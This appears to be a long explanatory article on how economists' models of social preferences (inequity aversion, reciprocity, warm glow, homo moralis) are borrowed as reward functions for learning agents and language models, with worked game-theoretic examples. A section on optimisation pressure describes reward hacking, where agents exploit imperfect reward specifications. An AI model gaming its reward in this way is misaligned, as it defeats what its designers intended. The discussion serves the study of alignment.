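# Economic models of human social preferences as reward functions for AI agents

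## From describing people to rewarding agents

Economists long assumed that people in markets and bargains maximise their own material payoff. From the 1980s on, laboratory experiments with real money showed that many people do not, so economists wrote formulas that count other people's payoffs as well as one's own. Preferences of this kind are called social preferences. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023), a review of three decades of such work, defines them as a willingness to sacrifice money or other resources to help or hurt other people, for the sake of fairness or to raise a group's joint payoff. Under this definition, both giving to charity and paying to punish a cheat can express a social preference.

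AI researchers have since adopted several of these formulas to reward software agents that learn by trial and error, and to write training examples for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The formulas stay much the same, but they are now used to shape how agents behave rather than to describe how people behave. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from that change.

### The games behind the formulas

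The formulas grew out of a few simple games. People play them for money, usually once and with anonymous strangers. Playing once and anonymously removes the selfish reasons for being kind, such as gaining a good reputation or hoping for a later favour.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum, say ten dollars, and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer because it is better than nothing, and a selfish proposer who expects this offers as little as possible.

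In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, say by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. A selfish second player keeps it all, so a selfish first player who expects this sends nothing, and both miss the gain. The public goods game creates a similar conflict within a group. Suppose four players have ten coins each and can put any number into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally. Each player gets back only half a coin for every coin they put in, so a selfish player puts in nothing. Four selfish players end with ten coins each, when they could have had twenty each by putting in everything.

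The prisoner's dilemma reduces the conflict to two players and two choices. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained a language model on a version in which two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so a selfish player defects. The argument weakens when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can then respond to the other's last move. The trust game, the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma are all social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

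Real players depart systematically from the selfish predictions. According to Fehr and Charness, dictators give away around 20% of the money on average, and ultimatum responders end up with roughly 40%. But when several responders compete for one proposer's offer, very unequal splits go through with few rejections. Some of the best-known formulas came from attempts to explain both patterns with one set of preferences.

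### How a reward produces behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. One example is Cleanup, a game that *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses to study cooperation. Five agents move about a grid that holds an apple field and a river. Waste collects in the river and slows the growth of apples, and each round starts with so much waste that no apples grow. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple but no reward for cleaning the river.

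The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. Here, apart from fines that agents can impose on each other, that number is 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else. The policy sets the probability of each available move for each view of the grid. Training starts from a nearly random policy and adjusts it over many rounds, making an action more likely if the results that followed were better than the agent's running estimate. The aim is to increase the total of all future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now.

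The agent learns whatever behavior raises its total reward, without being told to eat or clean. In Cleanup, an agent does best by staying in the field while another agent cleans, but if all five learn to do this, nobody cleans and none of them eats.

An intrinsic reward is a term that the designer adds to the environment's reward. Suppose the designer adds half a point for every apple that another agent eats. Cleaning that leads to six apples for the others now gives the cleaner 3 points, so a learner can discover that cleaning is worthwhile. Because the added term does not change the environment's rewards, researchers usually judge the group by its collective return, which counts only those rewards. The social preference formulas are more careful versions of this added half point.

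### One function, two jobs

An economist who watches a student give away two dollars out of ten wants a function that accounts for the choice. The method goes back to the idea of revealed preference: people choose what they prefer, so their choices show what they prefer and, with some assumptions, how strongly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the model of choice most common in AI work on human preferences, which allows for mistakes. The probability of choosing an option c is

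P(c) ∝ exp(θ · U(c)),

where U(c) is the expected utility of the option and θ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At θ = 0 the person chooses at random. If one option is better than another by one unit of utility, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 at θ = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at θ = 10. An economist working with this model looks for the utility function and the value of θ that make the recorded choices most probable. The choices come first, and the function is good if it fits them.

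An AI designer works in the opposite direction, starting with the function and using an algorithm to find choices that make its value large. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same expression, but replaces U with long-run reward and uses the number in front of it to control optimisation pressure. The designer therefore increases a quantity that, in models of people, describes how error-prone they are.

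One research programme uses the games twice, first to estimate the preferences that a language model's choices reveal, and then to generate training examples from the same kind of utility function. Chen, Hansen and Lu proposed this in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) carried it out in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, which describes it as a shift from descriptive evaluation to "prescriptive alignment".

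A formula that fits people's choices well does not guarantee good behaviour when used to reward an agent, most obviously because the agent may have far more options. A dictator-game player who divides ten dollars in whole dollars has eleven options. In Harvest, the companion game to Cleanup, an agent picks one of at least eight actions at each of 1,000 steps, so the number of possible sequences has more than 900 digits. A formula may rank the eleven splits just as people do and still give its highest score to a sequence that no experiment tested, which the laboratory data could not have ruled out.

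AI researchers call the general problem reward hacking, where an agent obtains reward in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that such an agent is often optimising the objective exactly as specified, and the fault lies in the specification. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the problem usually develops with reward functions learned from data. Early in training, high scores go together with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the agent towards behaviour that the data barely covered, where a high score no longer indicates quality.

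Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They drew a "true" reward function at random, mixed it with a second random one to make an imperfect stand-in, and optimised the stand-in harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This figure does not carry over to social preferences, because the reward functions had nothing to do with people. It does suggest that the failure is common but not inevitable, so each formula needs to be checked separately.

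A second gap would remain even with more data. Economists judge a formula by how well it matches what people do, but designers need it to match good behaviour, which nobody has written down. A formula that matches what people do very closely can still be some way from good behaviour.

### Why designers borrow

The first motive is that selfish learners fail to cooperate. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports that agents which each learn only from their own reward do not come to cooperate in Cleanup, in a harvesting game, or in a third game where some agents must give up some reward to pull a lever that lets others leave a room. Groups of people often do manage such problems, such as sharing a fishery or maintaining an irrigation system. Hughes and colleagues see two obstacles for a learner. It has to settle on cooperation with others who are still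 learning, and it has to connect a gain now with a much later loss to the group. A penalty for being ahead of the others removes the need to make that connection, because it arrives as soon as the agent takes too much.

When every agent receives the group's total reward, that total does not show whose action helped. If one agent cleans while four wander, all five receive the same reward, and training strengthens the wandering along with the cleaning. Hughes and colleagues call this the spurious reward problem and note that it gets worse as the number of agents grows. They add that agents trained on a group reward become too closely fitted to their partners, and that the group's total may be unavailable in realistic settings, for instance for privacy reasons.

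The privacy point also applies to the borrowed formulas, however, because the agents of Hughes and colleagues observe a running tally of every other player's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues object to this whole family of methods for that reason, and have each agent estimate how the others are doing from a model of its own reward. Some of the borrowed formulas also have the spurious reward problem. An altruistic formula that counts everyone's apples equally, for example, is the same as the group reward. Only formulas that keep the agent's own payoff distinct have an advantage, and that advantage is a matter of degree.

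The argument from openness applies mainly to language models. Their developers commonly instil values through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how evaluators choose between pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then guide the language model's training. Tennant and colleagues object that the resulting values depend on who the raters happened to be and are never stated explicitly for an overseer to see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues, in terms of voting theory, that pooling ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors amounts to an unstated rule for combining preferences, and that the result is not what society prefers. Chen and colleagues argue that an explicit formula lets people check how much weight a model puts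 on envy or guilt, compare that weight with those of human populations, and debate it in public.

This advantage is real but limited. Tennant and colleagues concede that a designer has to specify such rewards for each environment, while human raters can judge text on any subject. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists simplicity and inflexibility as weaknesses of predefined rewards and recommends combining them with learned ones. Knowing a weight in the formula is also not enough to know what a policy trained on it will do. In the apple example, anyone can inspect the added half point, but they can't tell from it who will end up doing the cleaning.

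Some researchers borrow these models for other reasons. Hughes and colleagues wanted both to understand human cooperation and to build agents that handle complex tasks in a human-like way. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) cites people's trust in machines as a reason to model agents on human altruism and fairness.

### Whether people are a standard

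All of this assumes that human social behaviour is worth copying. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, deny that observation can show this. Dishonesty does not become ethical because few people are honest, and in general no description of what people do implies anything about what anyone ought to do. An argument for copying people would need the further premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display, which Kim and colleagues consider clearly unacceptable because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery.

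If people will pay to reduce the payoff of someone who is better off, an accurate model of their preferences includes a term for envy, and an agent that uses the model as its reward function is rewarded for acting on envy.

Designers can answer that they need not copy the average person. They may leave out envy and keep guilt, or choose a formula that few people fit. But that choice rests on an ethical judgement that the experiments did not provide. Kim and colleagues make the same point about a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They attribute its good behaviour to its designers' choice of well-behaved pedestrians, and say it might have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street. Chen and colleagues take a similar view, claiming only that the moral formula they use makes the choice of values visible, not that it is the one true morality.

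A broader criticism concerns relying on preferences at all. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences in their place, a habit it traces to economic theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Social preference formulas are more explicit than most of that literature about what they count, but they are still utility functions, and closely fitting human choices does not show that the preferences are acceptable.

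The case for using these models as reward functions therefore depends on three different kinds of evidence. The first concerns whether the models describe people accurately, and if so, which people and in which games. The second concerns how agents trained on the models behave. The third concerns what happens under strong optimisation, when the search for the highest-scoring behaviour involves far more options, repetitions or computing power than people have when making the same choice.

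## The models and their formulas

A model of social preferences assigns a number, the player's utility, to each possible outcome of a game. A selfish player's utility is the player's own payoff. Social preference models add terms that may depend on other people's payoffs, on how those payoffs came about, or on the player's own action. In the formulas, xᵢ is the payoff of the player whose utility is being calculated, and xⱼ is another player's payoff.

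A single prisoner's dilemma shows how the models differ. Two cooperators earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. A player therefore earns 2 less by cooperating if the other cooperates (3 instead of 5) and 1 less if the other defects (0 instead of 1).

### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues adapted their formula for Cleanup from Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). Fehr and Schmidt wanted one set of preferences to explain both the fairly even splits of the ultimatum game and the very uneven ones that competition produces. When nine proposers bid for a single responder's agreement, the responder ended up with the whole sum after five or six rounds. Results from public goods games were also puzzling. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected,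 73% of players put nothing into the pot in the final round, but about 80% put in everything when players could pay to fine each other.

Their formula for a group of n players is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · (1/(n−1)) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · (1/(n−1)) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other players. The envy parameter α multiplies the average amount by which others are ahead of player i, and the guilt parameter β multiplies the average amount by which player i is ahead of them. Suppose two players split ten dollars into 6 and 4. With β = 0.25, the player who has 6 gets a utility of 6 − 0.25 · 2 = 5.5. With α = 0.5, the player who has 4 gets 4 − 0.5 · 2 = 3.

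Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1, a limit that matters much more under strong optimisation than in the laboratory. They put no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up one dollar to reduce the other's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 2 dollars at α = 1 and 1.25 dollars at α = 4. The comparison is self-centred, since player i ignores gaps between the other players.

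When proposers bid against each other, even those who strongly dislike inequality end up offering everything, because no single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome. If one holds back, another will win the deal, so each does better by outbidding the rest and shifting some of the inequality in their own favor.

In a public goods game, each coin in the pot returns a fraction a to every player. A contributor loses 1 − a on each coin and gains at most β from reduced inequality, so a player with β below 1 − a never contributes. In the game where four players share a doubled pot, a is 0.5, so only players with β above 0.5 might contribute. If even one player is below that level, all four contribute nothing in equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing only their own choice), because the others would mind being behind the free rider.

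When players can fine each other, envy helps sustain contributions instead of undermining them. A contributor who hates being behind will pay to reduce a free rider's payoff, and the threat of a fine can keep even selfish players contributing. In a group of four, one player with α = 1.5 and β = 0.6 can enforce full contributions if each coin of fine costs the punisher less than 0.2 coins, though there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. A designer who removes envy from the formula because it seems undesirable also removes this reason to punish free riders.

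### All-or-nothing choices

Both penalties are linear, meaning that each extra dollar of inequality hurts as much as the one before. Consider a dictator who has 10 units and gives away g, with g no more than 5. The dictator keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g, so

U = (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g.

If β is above 0.5, each unit given raises utility until the split is even, and the dictator stops there because giving more would cost money and put the dictator behind. If β is below 0.5, each unit given lowers utility, so the dictator gives nothing. The best choice therefore jumps from 0 to 5 when β rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

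Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data clearly refute this prediction. In one experiment they cite, around 20% of dictators gave nothing, another 20% gave half, and 60% gave an amount in between. They propose making guilt grow faster than the gap. For example, if the penalty is 0.05 times the square of the dictator's lead, the best gift is 2.5 units. They kept the linear form for simplicity and argue that the change would not affect their main results in the other games.

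Other linear formulas have the same problem. The simplest altruistic formula,

Uᵢ = xᵢ + w · xⱼ,

adds the other player's payoff with a fixed weight w. (Social value orientation expresses much the same weight as an angle.) An altruistic dictator gives nothing if w is below 1 and all 10 units if it is above 1. An even split is never the only best choice, because the formula counts the total and ignores the gap.

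Envy has a smoother effect in the ultimatum game. A responder who accepts an offer of s out of 10, with s below 5, is behind by 10 − 2s and gets s − α(10 − 2s). Rejecting gives both players nothing, and so a utility of 0. The lowest acceptable offer is therefore

s = 10α / (1 + 2α).

The cutoff is 2.5 at α = 0.5, about 3.3 at α = 1 and about 4.4 at α = 4. It approaches 5 as α grows but never reaches it, so the responder always accepts an even split. The responder still either accepts or rejects any given offer with certainty, but the cutoff rises gradually with α.

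A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half out of guilt. A proposer with β below 0.5 who knows the responder's α offers the smallest amount the responder will accept. Even a completely selfish proposer offers 44% of the money to a responder known to have α = 4, so a generous offer is poor evidence that the proposer is generous. Likewise, if a trained agent shares only with partners who can punish it, its sharing is poor evidence of generosity.

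### Shares and weights

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, set out to explain much the same mixture of results, including the ultimatum game, the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a player cares about two quantities, the player's own payoff and the player's share of the total:

Uᵢ = v(xᵢ, tᵢ), with tᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + … + xₙ).

If everyone earns zero, they set the share to 1/n. For any fixed amount of money, utility is highest when the player's share is exactly 1/n. The model leaves the shape of v open, but a convenient two-player version is

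Uᵢ = a · xᵢ − (b/2)(tᵢ − ½)²,

where a is the weight on money and b is the weight on having a fair share. A dictator with 10 units then keeps a share of ½ + 10a/b, up to the whole sum. With a = 1 and b = 50, the dictator keeps 7 and gives 3. Because the penalty is curved, intermediate gifts arise without any extra assumption.

With more than two players, one kind of inequity aversion can penalise an outcome that the other does not. Suppose three players earn 10, 5 and 0. The middle player has exactly a third of the total, so the share formula gives no penalty. Fehr and Schmidt's formula penalises that player for both envy of the first and guilt towards the third.

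Charness and Rabin questioned whether dislike of inequality was the right explanation at all. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), they point out that a responder who rejects a mean ultimatum offer reduces inequality and takes revenge in one move. The game cannot show which of the two the responder wanted. They also wanted to account for people who give up money to help someone who is already better off, which inequity aversion rules out. Their two-player formula is

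Uᵢ = (1 − λ) · xᵢ + λ · xⱼ.

The weight λ equals ρ when player i is ahead and σ when player i is behind. If the other player has misbehaved, λ falls by a further amount θ. (At equal payoffs λ has no effect, since both terms then contain the same number.)

Several theories correspond to ranges of ρ and σ in this formula. A competitive player has a negative or zero weight in both positions. Inequity aversion requires a positive ρ and a negative σ. The two-player Fehr-Schmidt formula is the case where ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0, as regrouping its terms shows. Charness and Rabin favour what they call social-welfare preferences, where both weights are positive and ρ is at least as large as σ. Such a player likes to see either player gain, but cares more about whoever has less.

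With θ = 0, social-welfare preferences cannot explain why anyone rejects an ultimatum offer, since rejection hurts both players. Charness and Rabin therefore need θ to account for punishment. They admit that the short formula does not fully define "misbehaved", and they develop a fuller and much more complicated model in an appendix.

### Reciprocity

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, tried to define good and bad behaviour precisely. He wanted to capture three facts: people sacrifice money to help those who are kind to them, sacrifice money to hurt those who are unkind, and do less of both as the sacrifice becomes more expensive.

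His model measures kindness by comparing what a player gives with what the player could have given. Let player i believe that player j will make a certain choice. Each option open to i then leads to some payoff for j. Rabin takes the highest of these payoffs and the lowest one among the efficient options (those where nobody could gain without someone losing), and treats the midpoint as fair. Player i's kindness is

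fᵢ = (j's payoff − j's fair payoff) / (j's highest payoff − j's lowest possible payoff).

If i has no way of affecting j's payoff, kindness is zero. Utility is then

Uᵢ = xᵢ + f̃ⱼ · (1 + fᵢ),

where f̃ⱼ is how kind i believes j is being. To work that out, i needs a belief about what j is doing and another about what j expects i to do. When f̃ⱼ is positive, i gains from being kind in return. When it is negative, i gains from being unkind.

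In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating always has a kindness of ½ and defecting a kindness of −½. Against a cooperator, cooperating instead of defecting adds ½ · (½ + ½) = ½ to the kindness term of the player's utility but reduces the player's payoff by 2, so the player defects. Multiplying all the payoffs by X changes this loss to 2X, so the player cooperates with a cooperator once X is below ¼. Against a defector, cooperating lowers both the kindness term and the payoff, so the player defects at any stakes.

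Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria when the stakes are low. Rabin shows that simple altruism can't produce both equilibria in his own version of the game, where a player who helps a cooperator sacrifices 2X to give the other 4X, while a player who helps a defector sacrifices only X to give 5X. Anyone altruistic enough to make the first sacrifice would also make the second. He also considers a player who has no choice but to cooperate. The partner receives the same payoff as before but owes no gratitude, and so defects.

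His model treats each player as choosing a complete plan at the start, which causes trouble when players move in turn. The second mover in a prisoner's dilemma may plan to cooperate whatever happens, and the model allows this plan even after the first mover has defected. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, remove the problem by making players update their beliefs about each other's kindness after every move. Their formula is

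Uᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ · κᵢⱼ · λᵢⱼ,

where Yᵢⱼ is how strongly i cares about reciprocity towards j, κᵢⱼ is i's kindness to j, and λᵢⱼ is how kind i believes j is to i (unrelated to the weight λ of Charness and Rabin). Kindness is again the gap between what a player gives and a fair midpoint, but measured in money and not as a fraction.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger leave wasteful options out of the lower end of the range when they define the midpoint. Suppose the first mover gets a third option that costs each player 1,000. If that option set the lower end, the midpoint would fall and ordinary defection would count as kind.

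Cooperation counts as kinder when the second mover believes the first mover expected defection in return. Suppose the first mover has cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the first mover expected cooperation in return, then by that expectation cooperating would give the second mover 3 and defecting would give 1. The midpoint is 2, so the kindness is 1. If the first mover expected defection, cooperating would give 5 instead of 1. The midpoint is then 3, so the kindness is 2. Cooperating back lowers the second mover's payoff by 2 and raises the first mover's by 3. The second mover therefore cooperates for certain if Y is above ⅔ and defects if it is below ⅓.

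Between those values, neither response is stable. If the second mover is sure to return the favour, the first move is no longer kind enough to make the second mover want to return it. In equilibrium, the second mover cooperates with probability 2 − 2/(3Y), which is ⅔ at Y = ½. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger find the same pattern with their own payoffs, with limits of 0.5 and 1.

The scale of the payoffs also affects the two measures of kindness in opposite ways. Rabin's fraction stays the same when all payoffs grow, so money outweighs kindness at high stakes. In the later model, the reciprocity term multiplies two amounts of money, so multiplying every payoff by 10 multiplies that term by 100, while the cost of being kind grows only tenfold. Scale matters for software agents because their points have no natural size. Rescaling a game's rewards leaves the Fehr-Schmidt thresholds unchanged but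 can turn a reciprocal agent into a selfish one, or the other way round.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, combine the two approaches by letting kindness depend on both the outcome and the intention. In simplified form,

Uᵢ = xᵢ + R · Σ (kindness of j · effect of i's response on j's payoff),

where R is the strength of i's reciprocity and the sum runs over i's moves. The kindness of j is the amount by which i expects to end up ahead of or behind j, multiplied by an intention factor. That factor is 1 if j acted on purpose and had a real alternative, and lower otherwise. Falk and Fischbacher designed the model to explain why the same consequences provoke different responses in different settings, along with results from ultimatum, gift-exchange and public goods games. Charness and Rabin note that it treats two kinds of refusal differently. A player resents someone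 who refuses to share equally more than someone who merely refuses to come out behind.

### Warm glow and conditional cooperation

James Andreoni's model of impure altruism, published in 1989 and 1990, grew out of two puzzles about charity. If donors care only about how much a charity receives, a government grant paid for by taxing them should reduce their gifts by the same amount. Someone who wants to give 20 would give 10 after paying a tax of 10 that went to the same cause. Real donors reduced their gifts by much less. Under the same assumption, almost everyone in a large population would leave the giving to a few others, yet millions of people donate.

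Andreoni's utility function has three arguments:

Uᵢ = U(cᵢ, G, gᵢ),

where cᵢ is the donor's own consumption, G is the total amount of the public good, and gᵢ is the donor's own gift. The gift therefore counts twice, once as part of G and once for itself. The second effect is the warm glow. A tax-funded grant raises G but gives no warm glow, so donors do not cut their own gifts one for one. If G drops out of the function, only warm glow remains, and the donor no longer cares what the gift achieves. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger place warm glow outside both of the main families of models, since it depends neither on how payoffs are distributed nor on anyone's kindness.

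In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest warm-glow formula adds a bonus v for cooperating. Players cooperate if v is greater than the payoff they lose by cooperating, which is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

Conditional cooperation is different in kind, because it describes what people do and not what they value. Economists write it as a contribution schedule,

gᵢ = h(average contribution of the others),

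where h rises with the average. If every member of a group contributes 80% of what the others gave in the last round, contributions that start at 10 coins fall to 8, then 6.4, then about 5.1. Nobody in the group needs to be selfish for cooperation to decay.

Different preferences can produce the same schedule. In a two-player public goods game, a player who follows Fehr and Schmidt's formula with β above 1 − a matches the other player's contribution exactly. While the player has given less than the other, each extra coin costs 1 − a but reduces guilt by β, so the player keeps giving. Beyond the other's contribution, each coin still costs 1 − a and also adds envy. A reciprocal player may match as well, but out of gratitude. An observer can't infer the motive from the schedule alone, although the two types of player would respond differently if a computer had set the other's contribution.

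### Homo moralis

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) arrived at their formula from evolutionary theory and not from a set of laboratory results. They asked which preferences would survive if people could not observe each other's preferences but met others of their own type more often than chance. The answer was a utility function they named homo moralis:

Uᵢ = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x).

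Here x is the player's own strategy, y is the other's strategy, and π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y. The second term is what the player would earn if the other also played x. A player with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 chooses whatever would be best if everyone did the same. (This κ has nothing to do with the kindness κᵢⱼ of the reciprocity model.)

The evolutionary argument is easiest to see for a rare type whose members meet each other with probability κ and everyone else with probability 1 − κ. The type's average material payoff equals the expression above, so members who act as if they were maximising that expression earn the highest average payoff the type can achieve.

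Against a cooperator, a homo moralis player gets 3 from cooperating and 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ from defecting. It therefore cooperates if κ is above ½. Against a defector, it gets 3κ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if κ is above ⅓.

Although these numbers resemble altruism, the formula contains no term for the other player's payoff. The difference matters in a dictator game where each player is equally likely to be the dictator. If both follow the rule "give g", each earns 5 on average whatever g is, because each player gives g in one role and receives g in the other. Universalising the rule provides no reason to give, so a player with any κ below 1 keeps everything. This result depends on utility being linear in money. If an extra unit is worth more to someone who has little, sharing becomes a good rule for everyone to follow.

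### The prisoner's dilemma compared

The thresholds come from comparing the utility of cooperating with the utility of defecting, holding the other player's move fixed. For the share formula, the weight on money is 1. For the Dufwenberg-Kirchsteiger formula, both players move at once, and the cooperator expected the other player to cooperate. The table omits Falk and Fischbacher's model, whose basic version covers games in which players take turns.

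| Model | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | never | never |
| Inequity aversion, Fehr and Schmidt | β > 0.4 | never |
| Share of the total, Ockenfels and Bolton | b > 16 | never |
| Weights ahead and behind, Charness and Rabin | ρ > 0.4 | σ > 0.2, or σ − θ > 0.2 after misbehaviour |
| Simple altruism | w > ⅔ | w > ¼ |
| Reciprocity, Rabin | stakes factor X < ¼ | never |
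| Reciprocity, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Y > 4/9 | never |
| Warm glow | v > 2 | v > 1 |
| Homo moralis | κ > ½ | κ > ⅓ |

If the other player cooperates, a player's utility is 3 from cooperating and 5 − 5β from defecting, so cooperating is better when β is above 0.4. Guilt cannot make a player cooperate with a defector, because the player would then be behind and feel envy instead. Two players with β above 0.4 can settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and the formula alone does not determine which.

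Envy (α) affects the chances of cooperation even though it is absent from the threshold. A player with α = 0.6 and β = 0.6 does better by cooperating only if the other player cooperates with a probability above 0.8. If α is 2, that probability has to be above about 0.92. When agents start training with nearly random policies, their partners defect about half the time, so agents with these preferences would at first learn to defect.

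Altruism produces a stranger pattern, in which a player with w = 0.5 defects against a cooperator but cooperates with a defector. Helping a cooperator lowers the player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, while helping a defector lowers it by 1 and raises the other's by 4. Helping a defector therefore adds more to the total payoff. When two such players meet, one cooperates and the other defects, unless they randomise. Warm glow produces the same pattern when v is between 1 and 2, and homo moralis does when κ is between ⅓ and ½.

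This pattern depends on the payoffs as much as on the models. In the version that Tennant and colleagues used, the lone defector earns 4 instead of 5, and cooperating costs 1 whatever the other player does. The two thresholds then coincide at w = ⅓ for altruism, at v = 1 for warm glow and at κ = ⅓ for homo moralis. Inequity-averse players need only β above ¼ to cooperate with a cooperator, but they still never cooperate with a defector. A weight that works in one game may therefore fail in an almost identical one, although in some models no weight makes a player cooperate with a defector.

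### What each formula needs to know

A designer can use a formula as a reward only if the training environment can supply its inputs. Warm glow needs the least information because it depends only on the agent's own act. In Cleanup, it could be a bonus for removing a piece of waste. But the designer has to decide which acts count as gifts, and the agent collects the bonus even if no apples grow.

Inequity aversion, altruism and the weights ρ and σ all require the other players' payoffs. The share formula requires only the agent's own payoff and the group's total, which partly answers the privacy objection raised against the agents of Hughes and colleagues. In a game with many steps, the designer must also choose the period over which to compare payoffs. An agent that has just eaten an apple is not meaningfully ahead if the others ate theirs a moment earlier, so Hughes and colleagues compare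 rewards smoothed over time.

Conditional cooperation requires a record of what the others contributed. It also has no quantity to maximise, so the designer has to invent one, such as a penalty for deviating from the contribution schedule. The experiments did not measure this penalty.

Homo moralis requires the payoff that would result if everyone behaved like the agent. In a two-by-two game, the designer can find this in the payoff table, but in Cleanup the designer would have to run five copies of the agent together. Each copy must follow the agent's whole policy rather than repeat its latest action. If all five cleaned at every step, nobody would eat, so a formula applied to one action at a time would count cleaning as a mistake.

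Reciprocity models need the most information. The kindness of an act depends on the options the other player turned down, so the designer has to work out what the other agent could have done and what would have followed. That is simple with two options but very hard with eight or more actions at each of 1,000 steps. The formulas also depend on beliefs. To test the Dufwenberg-Kirchsteiger model on people, *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games* (Dhaene and Bouckaert, 2007) had to collect data on what players expected of each other and what they thought the other expected of them. A trained agent may have nothing that corresponds to such beliefs, or the designer may be unable to read them.

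The designer also cannot leave the beliefs out. Rabin demonstrates this with two people who would rather spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see an opera or a boxing match. Suppose the second person goes to the boxing match. If the first thinks the second expected company there, the choice seems neither kind nor unkind, and the first prefers to go too, out of self-interest. If the first thinks the second expected the first to be at the opera, the same choice seems spiteful, and at low stakes the first prefers to stay at the opera alone. The first person's ranking reverses even though the second person's action is the same, so no reward that depends only on the two actions can reproduce the reversal.

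Simpler substitutes give up part of the theory. In *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, utility is the player's own payoff plus θ times the other player's, where θ represents an emotional state that depends on status and on how the other player has behaved. A designer could let such a weight rise after helpful acts and fall after harmful ones. Fehr and Schmidt suggest an even simpler method, which is to let α and β stand in for a reaction to intentions, since people usually infer intentions from unequal outcomes. This works as long as inequality results from choices, but when it results from luck, an agent that is ahead only because it started next to the apples provokes the same envy as one that took more than its share.

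## Human experiments on inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt claimed that one set of preferences could account for behaviour in several games, so they needed values for α and β as well as a formula. In their 1999 paper, they estimated α from the offers that responders reject in the ultimatum game and β from the offers that proposers make. This gave a population with four types of people. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to a sum of 10.

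| Share of people | Envy α | Guilt β | Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | Gift as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 5 |

The average α in this population is 0.85 and the average β is 0.315. Dictators in it would give away 2 out of 10 on average, which matches the 20% that real dictators give. But 60% of them would give nothing and 40% would give half, whereas most of the real dictators in the experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cited gave something in between. The formula therefore predicts the average gift but describes few of the individual dictators, and later experiments showed the same problem.

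### Two decades of estimates

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, gathered 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. They gave more weight to precise estimates and accounted for many articles supplying several estimates. On average, people disliked both being behind, with a mean α of 0.467, and being ahead, with a mean β of 0.331. There is a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 0.302 and 0.642 for α, and between 0.266 and 0.396 for β.

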